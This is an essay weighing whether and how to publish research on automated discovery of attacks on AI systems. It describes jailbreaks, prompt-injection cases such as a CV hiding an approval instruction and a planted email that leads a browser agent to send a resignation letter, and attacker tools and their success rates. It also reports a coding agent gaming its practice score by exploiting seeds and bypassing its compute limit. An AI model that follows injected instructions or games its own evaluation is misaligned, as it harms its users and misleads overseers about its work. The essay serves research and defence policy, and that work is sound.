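# Impact statements for research that automates the discovery of attacks on AI systems

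## What an impact statement weighs, and what automated attack discovery is

Many researchers who study the security of AI systems no longer look for weaknesses by hand. They build attack-discovery automation, which is software, often an AI agent, that searches for working attacks without a person devising each one. Once the software works, they have to decide what to publish, which could include a paper describing the method, the code, a sample of the attacks it found, and a trained model that produces more of them. Each item lets other researchers check the result and build defences, but could also help someone who wants to break a system that people rely on. This potential for both protective and harmful use is called dual use, and it is hard to avoid in attack-discovery automation because the software works the same way for anyone who runs it.

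An impact statement is the part of a paper that describes whom the work may help and whom it may harm. Some venues call it an ethics or broader-impact section, and several security conferences now require one. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) drew up a checklist for papers that introduce attacking agents. Authors using the checklist name several groups that the work affects, describe concrete ways a malicious person might use it, weigh harm against benefit, and explain why they went ahead. They also reduce each harm or admit that it remains, tell defenders how to protect themselves, and consider how better AI models would change the whole assessment. That last item, which matters a good deal for automated tools, is Happe and Cito's own addition.

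### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and AI agents

Companies train their language models to refuse some requests, and often place a filter around the model. Such training and filters are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) measures its own attack with a common test set. One of the milder requests in that set is for a guide to cheating in online exams. If a model refuses the plain request but writes the guide when someone words it differently, the second wording is a jailbreak. The model's output is text, and any harm depends on what a reader does with it.

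In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data. David C therefore expects that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection completely, although they can rule out SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

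Attacks can do more harm when the model is an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or email. In general, according to David C, the damage can be as bad as anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

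### Three kinds of automation

Automated search can now succeed where people have mostly failed. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) targeted commercial filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, and built what they believe is the first fully automated method to find universal jailbreaks against one of the strongest. But "automated" can describe several setups, and what a team releases by publishing depends on the setup.

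In one form of automated attack discovery, a language model learns to write inputs that break another model. The attacker that Limbach and colleagues trained needs to see only the target's answers (black-box access), not its internal numbers (white-box access). They tested it on a model protected by a defence called Circuit Breakers, using 40 harmful requests not used in training and allowing 512 tries at each. Its attack success rate, measured here as the share of requests for which at least one try worked, was 72%, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. An automated judge scored the attempts. When the team had humans check the scoring, they found that such judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, but the new attacker was still well ahead after correction.

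Limbach and colleagues intend to release their code and the trained attacker without restriction. Anyone who can run a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could then reuse it. OpenAI withheld its own attacker, GPT-Red, from outsiders and published only a description of the training and the results. It trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI reports that, in a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found attacks on the company's GPT-5.1 model in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. NVIDIA researchers have presented an open-source program that attacks AI agents. According to SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026), it can run on a small open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, for between a 75th and a 125th of the cost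 of using leading commercial models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or repair it centrally, so its maker cannot cut off a user who misbehaves.

In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote new attack algorithms, which are programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves. Each agent started with 33 published methods, their results and a script that scored new methods using a fixed amount of computation. It then proposed, coded and tested changes about a hundred times. Against an open-weight filter model from OpenAI, the best new algorithm got 80% of 40 weapons-related requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning old ideas, and new ideas were rare.

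The team released all the attacks the agents discovered, along with the evaluation code. Reusing them requires white-box access to the target, some competence and a fair amount of computing power, so anyone misusing them would probably be attacking open-weight models. The intended users are researchers who test defences. They need adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to break, because a defence that passes a fixed test often fails against an opponent who has studied it. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search.

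**Agents that attack ordinary software** break into computers and networks, as a hired tester would. They are offensive security tools, which means software written to test defences by attacking them, but anyone who obtains one can also use it on a network whose owner never agreed to a test. Their targets need not be AI systems, but publishing them raises much the same problem, which security researchers have argued about since the 1990s. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers that present such agents. The code was released for 39% of the papers, another 11% included the instructions that drive the agent, and 43% did not mention availability. Only 7% stated that the code was withheld for security reasons or offered through gated access, which means giving a tool only to people whom someone has checked.

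### One attack, or a means of finding attacks

A paper that reveals a single attack gives readers one working example against one weakness. Researchers generally know whose system is affected, so they can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed time for repair. The attack is much less useful once the repair is released. When a paper reveals a method for finding attacks, there is no single maker to warn. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a traditional exploit as code written against one concrete target, and likens building an attacking agent to teaching a class of students how to break into things.

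Volume is the most obvious difference. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that takes a goal in plain language, picks from more than 45 known attacks, runs them and reports what worked. One operator used it to launch 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, in roughly three hours, and about 85% succeeded without the operator writing any code. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) rightly cautions that a mid-sized model from April 2025 is easy to attack and that the 85% rate is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The success rate matters less here than access and scale. Dheekonda told the outlet that these are what change, and that the techniques were already public. That is a fair defence of the individual techniques, but it is also a concession, since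 people can now run attacks by describing what they want, without the scripting skill this used to require.

A released tool can also work on targets its developers never tried. Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker against a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then used it against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a filter whose design they did not know. An automated judge rated 92.5% of its requests successful, slightly more than for a version trained on GLM itself. The agents in *Claudini* developed their algorithms on three small models, using a task that involved no real attack. The best algorithm then achieved prompt injection in all 50 test cases against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist it, compared with 82% for the best older method after tuning. However, Limbach and colleagues found that transfer weakens when the training target and the new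 target differ greatly in robustness.

Attack tools can also improve after release, because most attacking agents consist of a fixed program wrapped around a language model, and the user can replace the model. Happe and colleagues note that when a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, the reported success rate of one existing software-attacking agent was 16 to 25 times higher. A tool's developer does nothing to cause such an increase and cannot prevent it. OpenAI counts the same effect as an advantage of its in-house attacker, which gets stronger as the underlying models do. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, only two acknowledged that better models would make their tool more open to abuse.

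This does not apply equally to everything a team might release. The loop in *Claudini* depends heavily on the model that drives it. With Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.6, it far outperformed tuned versions of the older methods, but with GLM-5.1 it fell short of them. The algorithms the loop produced are ordinary code and do not change. A trained attacker is also fixed once its weights are public, and it may well become less effective as developers train against it. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against that model. Today's success rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger of a fixed attacker, at least at first, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a loop that anyone can run with next year's model.

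### Three positions on release

Teams that publish only part of their work do not agree on which part is dangerous. Limbach and colleagues release the trained attacker but withhold the prompts it wrote, reasoning that using a finished prompt takes no skill or computing power. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which also concerns a trained attacker, follows similar reasoning. Its code and full transcripts of attacks on open-weight models are to be released, but the strings that worked against commercial systems stay private. *JailBound* (2026) provides code and overall results but withholds the trained models, prompts and attack records. *FORGE* (2026), a study of planting false documents for AI agents that do research, describes its strategies but withholds the scripts that would build such attacks automatically.

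These choices imply different assumptions about the attacker. Withholding finished prompts hinders an unskilled person who would copy one, while withholding scripts or trained models hinders a person with some skill who wants attacks in bulk. Few statements specify which attacker the authors have in mind.

*Claudini* released everything, with an impact statement of one short paragraph. It acknowledges that malicious actors could use the work to refine their own attacks, but makes four claims in response: the attacks are not much stronger than earlier ones, they need white-box access, the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and staying silent helps only attackers, who would find the weaknesses anyway. A reader who doubts these factual claims has reason to doubt the decision to release everything.

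Those who favour full publication believe that capable attackers already have equivalent methods, so openness mostly benefits defenders. Those who favour withholding believe that a working tool gives harmful abilities to people who would otherwise lack them, before anyone can protect the systems at risk. Those who favour partial release believe that authors can separate what defenders need from what attackers want, through omissions, gated access or coordinated disclosure. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how strong attackers already are, how large the marginal uplift is (what a publication adds to the abilities attackers could get without it), whether published attacks lead to safer designs, whether advance warning helps when there is no single flaw to repair, and whether having to write an impact statement changes what authors release.

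## The case for publishing in full

*Claudini* gives two arguments for its full release, which also includes its own versions of the older methods. The impact statement mostly argues that attackers gain little. The rest of the paper appeals to a rule about testing defences that researchers adopted well before coding agents could do this kind of work. Both arguments depend on what the agents managed to do.

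### What the agents achieved

The 33 older methods in the agents' starting library date from 2019 to 2026. To compare them fairly, the team rewrote them for a single task and removed most parts used only for jailbreaking. The team measured progress by loss, a number that falls as a model becomes more likely to produce exactly the text an attacker wants. The agents practised on one set of examples, and the team scored their algorithms on examples the agents had never seen.

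Practice scores alone would have misled the team. In one run, an agent lowered its loss by picking lucky random starting points, and later got around the limit on computation by starting each attempt from the result of the previous one. Its practice loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but its algorithm was no better. The team marked these versions as cheating and excluded them when choosing the best algorithm.

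For the attack on OpenAI's filter model, each agent practised on a single harmful request, using about a three-hundredth of the computation allowed in the final test. The team ran the experiment twice, and the second agent could not see the first one's work. The best algorithms from the two runs got 30 and 32 of the 40 test requests past the filter, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. The older methods had performed almost perfectly on the practice request, so they mainly failed to generalise to new ones.

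In the other main experiment, the algorithms had to make three small models produce random strings of text. Random strings offer no shortcuts, so an algorithm can improve only by searching better. For comparison, the team used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 older methods. The agent beat the best of those 2,500 trials by its sixth experiment. The team then used the algorithms from this experiment to attack Meta's hardened model.

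Most of these results came from Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, matched it, and the two independently found the same algorithm with slightly different settings. The team used Kimi through a $20 subscription and Claude through a $200 one. Each run also used five A100 graphics processors, data-centre chips that many companies rent out.

The agents relied heavily on earlier research. When the team replaced the library of 33 methods with a single method from 2023, the best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both agents could still use the internet, although the team did not tell them to look for published attacks. Claude found one anyway and downloaded a small extra model to run it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it started with.

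### Are the new attacks much stronger?

The impact statement also makes a fifth claim, that publication helps defenders. Its claim that the attacks are not much stronger than earlier ones is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which calls the algorithms "state-of-the-art", and with the introduction, which reports a significant improvement on every existing method. Researchers have an obvious incentive to call a result large when they present it as a contribution and small when they discuss its dangers. In this case, the evidence partly supports the claim that the attacks are not much stronger.

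One reason is that the lead over older methods shrank when the team revised the paper. The abstract that the machine-learning conference ICML lists for *Claudini* still gives the figures from the first version, of March 2026:

| Target | Version of the paper | Best older method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter model | March 2026 | at most 10% | 40% |
| OpenAI's filter model | revised | 48% | 80% |
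| Meta's hardened model | March 2026 | 56% | 100% |
| Meta's hardened model | revised | 82% | 100% |

Against the filter, the lead shrank from at least fourfold to less than twofold. The older method that now scores 48% dates from 2024 and did not improve in the meantime, so the difference must come from how the team ran or scored it. (The revised appendix still gives 40%, apparently a leftover figure, for an algorithm that scores 75% in the main results.) The team sensibly concludes that existing attacks have a lot of untapped potential and that comparisons with untuned ones exaggerate what is new.

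The gains were also uneven. Averaged over five small models, the best agent-written algorithms had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. But an older method had the lowest loss on two of the five models, including one the agent had practised on.

The tests also did not measure harm. In the filter test, an attack succeeded if the request got past the filter, even though the model behind it might still refuse to answer. In the prompt-injection test, the attacker's goal was to make the model print one harmless word, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of whether an attacker could make an agent send money or delete files.

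On the other hand, a filter that stops 21 of 40 dangerous requests is much more useful than one that stops 8. A critic could add that today's success rate is a poor guide to how well the loop will work with better models. The team calls its results a lower bound on what research agents can do, because each experiment had to be a complete attack and the agents could not test half-formed ideas as a person would.

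That is a fair objection to the wording of the impact statement but a poor argument for withholding the code. The team adapted its loop from a public project by Andrej Karpathy in which coding agents improved the training of a small model. A competent reader could rebuild the loop from a description because it is so simple. To keep it from attackers, the team would have had to withhold the idea too, which other researchers were already applying to many other problems.

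### What the need for white-box access rules out

The claim about white-box access is compatible with the paper's most striking result, in which algorithms developed on small models defeated a much larger one, because transferring an algorithm is different from transferring a finished attack. An algorithm transfers if it also works when run afresh on a new model, whereas a finished attack transfers if text found by searching on one model also works on another with no further search.

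*Claudini*'s result is about the search algorithms themselves. Each of the 50 successful attacks on Meta's model came from a new search with full access to that model's weights. Outsiders cannot run the same search on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

An attacker could still run a search on an open-weight model and hope that the finished text works on a closed one. This possibility is well known. The method that most of the library builds on comes from a 2023 paper titled *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, measures transfer separately by counting how many of the prompts that jailbreak one model also jailbreak another.

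Robey's results also suggest that attackers of closed models may not bother with *Claudini*'s tool, because they have had a cheaper and simpler one since at least 2024. Robey could test the 2023 white-box method directly on only two models, both open. A black-box method in the same work, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents in fees per jailbreak.

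Open-weight models are a harder case. When a business builds a filter or an agent on one, every attacker has white-box access to the most important part of that system, so the need for such access is hardly an obstacle. The filter in *Claudini*'s own experiment is an open-weight model.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the 100% result comes from conditions that favour the attacker in two ways. The searches took account of the whole input, including the user's request, but an outsider attacking a company's system would not normally know all of that text. The team also searched directly among tokens, the numbered pieces into which a model splits text, and warns that the attacks printed in the paper may not split into the same pieces when entered as ordinary text. Still, the experiments don't show that attacks would fail without these advantages, and a determined attacker could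 work on both problems. The white-box claim is a good reason not to worry about closed commercial models, but a much weaker one for systems built on open-weight models.

### Would silence protect anyone?

An attack paper describes weaknesses that the model already had. That is true of every attack paper, however dangerous, so it cannot justify publication by itself. The harm a weakness does depends on how many people can exploit it, so the case for publishing also depends on whether attackers would have found the weakness without the paper.

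Some of the team's results support that claim. The two runs against OpenAI's filter produced very different algorithms with similar success rates, which suggests that many different attacks work and that withholding one would achieve little. On the random-text task, Claude and Kimi arrived at the same algorithm, which suggests that at least one of the new attacks is easy to rediscover. The work needed a subscription and some rented hardware. Because an open-weight model did as well as the best commercial one, a company could not have prevented the work by refusing to serve attackers.

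In the run without the library, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had only one older method to build on and did worse than Optuna, which had reached a loss of 1.41 on the same model just by tuning old methods. The agent was powerful largely because it could learn from published attacks. The release gives the next agent a better library than Claude had, with 33 methods in one consistent format, the scoring code and the new algorithms. If a good library makes that much difference, releasing one does help attackers, and the team's own experiment is the best evidence that it does.

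The team can reply that all 33 methods were already public. An attacker would presumably tell an agent to find them. The team did not do this in the reduced run, and Claude still found one. Assembling the library takes time and some competence, but no secret knowledge. The release saves attackers that work, which coding agents are making easier.

The claim that silence helps only attackers is still too strong, because silence would also have kept the tools from people who could run finished research code but would never reimplement thirty papers. That group is probably small, since running the code requires expensive hardware and some familiarity with machine learning. An experiment on 40 requests cannot show how small it is, or whether real attackers use methods like these at all.

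### Why defenders want working attacks

So far the argument has been that publication does little harm. The argument that it does good comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Researchers in that field learned to judge a defence by whether it survives adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to break it. Anyone who proposes a defence can always find some attack that it stops, so surviving older attacks may only mean that nobody has yet tried to break that particular defence.

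The best-known demonstration is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The share of defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they picked, each of which illustrated a different idea and had been accepted by a leading conference.

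In several cases the original test was too weak. The designers of one defence had stopped their test attack after ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues let the same kind of attack take larger steps, run longer and try again, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 7%. Accuracy for another defence fell from 50% to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues expected a third defence to hold because its evaluation was so careful, but they cut its accuracy from 30% to 11% by correcting the test attack's objective. None of this required new techniques. Designers had often reused someone else's attack on a different defence without rethinking it.

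Tramèr and colleagues thought earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually showed only the final, successful attack. Readers could copy it but could not see how anyone had found it or what had failed first. The thirteen case studies therefore describe the whole process, including the wrong guesses, and come with code for every attack. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the resulting guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention, although strong general defences remain rare.

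This reasoning supports publishing methods more strongly than publishing finished attacks. A defender who has the method can redesign the attack for a new defence, whereas a list of old attacks is useful mainly as a quick check. *Claudini* prints eighteen finished attacks in an appendix. They probably do little harm, because each closely fits its own test case, but informed testing does not require them.

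The informed-attacker rule can be criticised as unrealistic. Most real attackers do not know everything about the system they attack, and a defence that stops the less informed ones is worth having. A security specialist raised a related problem in the reviews that NeurIPS published of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The referee thought the paper important but considered "white-box" too vague a description of an attacker. A proper analysis would state exactly what the attacker can obtain, such as training data, internal numbers, scores or only final answers.

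Tramèr and colleagues write that the techniques behind the broken defences may have some merit, and that they object to the evidence for them. A company can reasonably use a filter that stops casual misuse, as long as it does not advertise the filter as secure against experts. Secrecy is also hard to rely on, since designs leak and the weights of open-weight models are public. The referee's point applies to *Claudini* too, because "white-box access" covers both an attacker who has only a downloaded model and one who also knows the rest of the input.

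Designers of new defences need working attack code to find out whether their defences have the same flaw, and other researchers need it to check that the attack was fair. A team could instead report that a defence fails and show the proof privately to its designers, but this would persuade only the people who saw the proof. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers before publication and offered them code or sample attacks. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied, and all twelve confirmed the results.

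### Two impact statements compared

The broader-impact statement of Tramèr and colleagues is also short, but it rests on different grounds from *Claudini*'s. They say they followed the computer security convention of telling the affected parties before the public, and that they know of no system in use that relies on any of the thirteen defences. They concede that someone might use their methodology to break a system that people rely on, now or in the future. They call this risk unavoidable, but say they firmly believe that the benefit to designers of defences outweighs it.

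A reader can check the first two statements, at least in principle. No measurement supports the belief about the balance of help and harm, and none supports *Claudini*'s. The belief was easy to accept in 2020 because the stakes were low. The attacks caused image classifiers in a laboratory to mislabel pictures, and each was built by hand for a defence that apparently nobody was using.

*Claudini* differs on both counts. Its targets are models that OpenAI and Meta had already released, so its team could not easily claim that nobody depends on them. Its algorithms also work on models they were not built for, and users do not need to understand why. The 2020 precedent supports publishing an attack on a research prototype after warning its designers, but it gives less support to releasing a general tool that works on products.

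Both statements also assume that the defender is the one who deserves help. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, reviewed the broader-impact statements that researchers on attacks wrote for NeurIPS 2020 and questioned their assumptions. They point out that attacks on machine learning can protect people from surveillance and control, and ask why so little research develops them for that purpose. It is clear enough whose side to take when the target is a filter that blocks requests about weapons, but it may not be when the target is a system that recognises faces in a crowd. A statement that counts all help to defenders as a benefit will miss this difference.

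### Automated attack as the minimum test

*Claudini* extends the informed-attacker rule with its proposed minimum test, and argues that a claim of robustness is not credible if the defence fails it. An automated search is easy to repeat and does not depend on the skill or enthusiasm of the person running it. Enthusiasm matters because designers of defences have little reason to try hard to break their own work.

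Tramèr and colleagues denied that this was possible. They wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no automated tool would ever be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively. They had some evidence from AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time. It had covered four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two of those four, both of which they had broken completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the other nine.

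Their referees were less sure, and one asked how many of the thirteen defences really needed an expert to break, since many had fallen to existing attacks with better settings. That question looks perceptive now, because *Claudini*'s agents beat every method in the library by recombining old methods and adjusting their settings. Unlike AutoAttack, which ran a fixed set of attacks, a coding agent can look at its own results and write a new attack. The objection that people can build a defence to stop any given attack has less force against a tool that changes its attack in response.

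But Tramèr and colleagues were also right about the limits of testing. A defence that fails an automated attack is weak, but one that passes may be strong or may have faced an agent that wasn't good enough. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others that *Claudini* cites, the best agents broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 21% of real ones from research. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second figure is probably out of date, but the gap shows how easily a pass could mislead. An agent that cheats on its own score, as Claude did, could also report that it had searched thoroughly when it had not. The team is therefore right to call such testing a "minimum", and the danger is that designers will treat a pass as proof of security.

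The library run shows why a common standard needs a common library and common scoring code. An agent that starts with one old method is a much weaker tester than one that starts with 33, so two laboratories could run "the automated test" and reach opposite conclusions about the same defence. This is the best argument for the part of *Claudini*'s release that looks most useful to attackers, because the collection of methods that saves them work also makes defenders' results comparable.

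Developers can test their models against automated attacks without publishing them. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it keeps inside the company. A company that can afford such a tool gets most of the defensive benefit without giving attackers anything. Supporters of full publication reply that few developers can afford one, and that outsiders must then rely on the company's own claims about how well its defences work. University researchers, small companies and anyone building on an open-weight model depend on tools that others have released. Full publication helps them most, but it may also help attackers, which is the best reason for withholding a tool.

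## The case for withholding the tool, in whole or in part

Security researchers have published attack tools for decades, so anyone who argues for withholding attacking agents has to explain why these agents are different. Happe and colleagues answer that older tools always had some limit that made release tolerable. Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made attacks, made attacks available to many more people, but the collection was fixed and the user picked each target. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails, can find flaws that nobody expected, but they take substantial equipment to run and produce only a list of findings.

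An attacking agent removes all of these limits at once. Its maker cannot predict what it will do, because a language model selects each action and may select a different one next time. The maker also cannot name the targets, since users supply a goal and the agent looks for a way to reach it. Users may know very little, because plain instructions now replace skills that took years to learn, and people who skip that training also miss the professional ethics that came with it. When a tool is risky in only one respect, its maker can compensate in another, for instance by limiting who gets a powerful program. Happe and colleagues argue that this no longer works when all the limits are removed together.

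Happe and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a developer gives an agent the best safeguards available to keep it within the systems it has permission to test. Later, a user swaps in a stronger language model, which gets around the safeguards. The developer's code has not changed, but the tool can now do things that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Happe and colleagues use the case to ask whether the developer deserves blame, but it also matters for the decision to release. A developer who had kept the tool could test it again with the new model and add protection, but one who had published it could not add it to the copies already in circulation.

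Requiring a person to approve each action protects a well-meaning tester from accidents, but it does not prevent misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack. Anyone with the source code can also find and delete the safeguards.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a team that withholds a tool can still release it later. This is probably the best argument for caution, because it holds even when nobody knows how dangerous the tool is. But a nervous team can always find a reason to keep waiting, and defenders may meanwhile go without a test they need.

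Happe and colleagues propose withholding a tool if it makes malicious use easier by significantly more than it helps defence. They acknowledge that this contradicts the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure. They also borrow an idea from biology, where some research needs approval because others could turn it into a weapon. Before the makers of a new attacking model published it, a review board would judge how easily it could spread, and a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would stay unpublished. If anything, the case for review is stronger here than in biology, because making a bioweapon requires an expensive laboratory and copying software requires almost nothing. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, since there is no agreed way to measure how much a tool helps attackers or defenders.

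### Published techniques as training data

Another argument for withholding applies to written descriptions as well as tools. Patrick Fussell, who leads the IBM team that simulates attackers for clients, makes it in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. A few years ago, someone who read about a new technique still had to build a test lab, work through failures and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. Language models trained on public blog posts, code and conference talks now help readers turn a technique into a working attack. Defenders therefore have less time, partly because people shared their work openly.

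Fussell thinks that sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, although he notes that real attackers eventually pick up every tool. Government-backed hackers adopted Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, almost as soon as it came out. He has changed his mind about the future because beginners can now put knowledge to use so quickly.

The essay does not measure how much any one write-up adds to a model's abilities, and there is a serious case that it adds little. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that developers cannot remove the danger by filtering attacks out of training data, because models can work out many attacks by reasoning about a particular system, without having memorised an example, and agents can look up whatever they lack. If so, keeping one technique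 out of the next training run would not slow attackers much.

Agents' ability to look things up helps Fussell's argument in another way, however. An agent that can search the web may be able to use a technique on the day it appears, without waiting for its developer to train a new model. The agents in *Claudini* did far worse without their library of published methods, which suggests that access to such material can make a large difference even to a strong model. The argument is therefore better if it covers everything agents can read, whether during training or afterwards.

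In that form, the argument counts against any clear description of an attack, including those that defenders write for each other. Fussell accepts much of this. He expects advanced work to move into invitation-only groups while the basics stay public, and sees early signs in tools that go only to known testers and conference talks that leave out the full code. Newcomers would find it harder to learn, and security teams that build their detection systems from public research would need private partnerships instead. In return, he says, new techniques would remain effective for longer. But a technique remains effective only while most defences miss it, so everyone outside the private groups would stay exposed to an attacker who works it out independently.

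### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In the most prominent decision to withhold in 2026, Anthropic announced on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model is general-purpose, and its hacking ability came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Over a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

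Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The company expected similar abilities to spread before long to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

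Some evidence suggests that the head start was useful. According to Happe and colleagues, Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. In a single release, 271 of the fixes came from work with Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use.

Two conditions favoured Anthropic. Developers can repair software flaws one by one, so every week of early access reduces what an attacker can later exploit. The company also runs the model on its own servers and can refuse a customer, which a research group cannot do after posting its code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because partners would pay for the model after using up their free allowance. By October 2026 it had replaced the temporary arrangement with a permanent programme for selling the dangerous model to security professionals it has checked, who apply for one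 of three levels of access.

### Choices between all and nothing

Most research teams do not run a service and need to publish something. They can choose among several kinds of partial release. Each denies attackers something but also makes the work less useful to other scientists.

| What the team does | What attackers lose | What science loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes aggregate results only | Knowledge of which attack works best on which system | The means to trace a surprising result to its cause |
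| Publishes cleaned examples, without the harmful or reusable details | Text they could copy and use | Assurance that the examples are typical and really worked |
| Releases the code but not the attack strings | Attacks that need no hardware or skill | Exact replication, and a quick first check for new defences |
| Sends code to people who ask for it | Anonymous access | Replication that does not depend on the authors' time and goodwill |
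| Gives checked users access on agreed terms | Use without accountability and, if the tool stays on the team's servers, a copy to keep | Contributions from people who cannot pass the check |
| Publishes after a delay | A head start over defenders | Speed, in a field where results age quickly |

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs standard tests for AI, mainly publishes aggregate results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried twelve types of jailbreak on eight open-weight models and reported results for eleven of the types. With the jailbreaks, the rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. They published an overall result for each model, but broke the results down by topic and kind of attack only for all eight models combined. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks.

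Their reasoning is more detailed than that of most impact statements. They considered the worst realistic harm from each item, not the typical harm, and treated every disclosure as irreversible. Among other things, they asked whether attackers lack information or materials, since a published fact matters more when attackers are held back by missing information. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined results.

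MLCommons reached a different answer on child sexual exploitation. No one has a lawful use for the content, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse. Statistics about a topic can therefore be worth publishing even when the topic is among the most harmful. MLCommons plans to release these results once it can attach margins of error. For now it withholds every model's breakdown by topic because its automated judge is not accurate enough, not because the figures might help attackers.

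MLCommons took all its attacks from earlier papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an attacker can still find the techniques. Secrecy denies the attacker a tested collection and a guide to what works best. The other reason Maple and colleagues give is more convincing. If the prompts were public, developers could train their models on them and score well without making the models any safer. That would be a good reason to withhold a test even if nobody wanted to misuse it.

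The secrecy also hinders scientific research. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be truly robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. They add that the automated judge may be wrong. Outside researchers could investigate if they had the prompts, but without them they have to wait for MLCommons to do so.

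*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) withholds something narrower, the templates and tools the team used to produce content. The study showed that ordinary people can influence the answers of services that search the web and cite sources. After the team published posts about a concept it had invented, eight of ten services cited the posts within a week. The statement on dual use gives three reasons for publishing: a trade in this kind of manipulation already exists, the measurements help defenders more than manipulators, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The team may release aggregate measurements after a review.

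The paper gives good evidence that this trade already exists. The researchers paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts, and one service cited a post within an hour. But if posts are this easy to buy, withholding the templates can do little to stop a manipulator who has $14. Withholding them probably does little harm to science either, because another team can test the main finding by writing its own posts. The statement would be more accurate if it said that this precaution has a small benefit and little downside.

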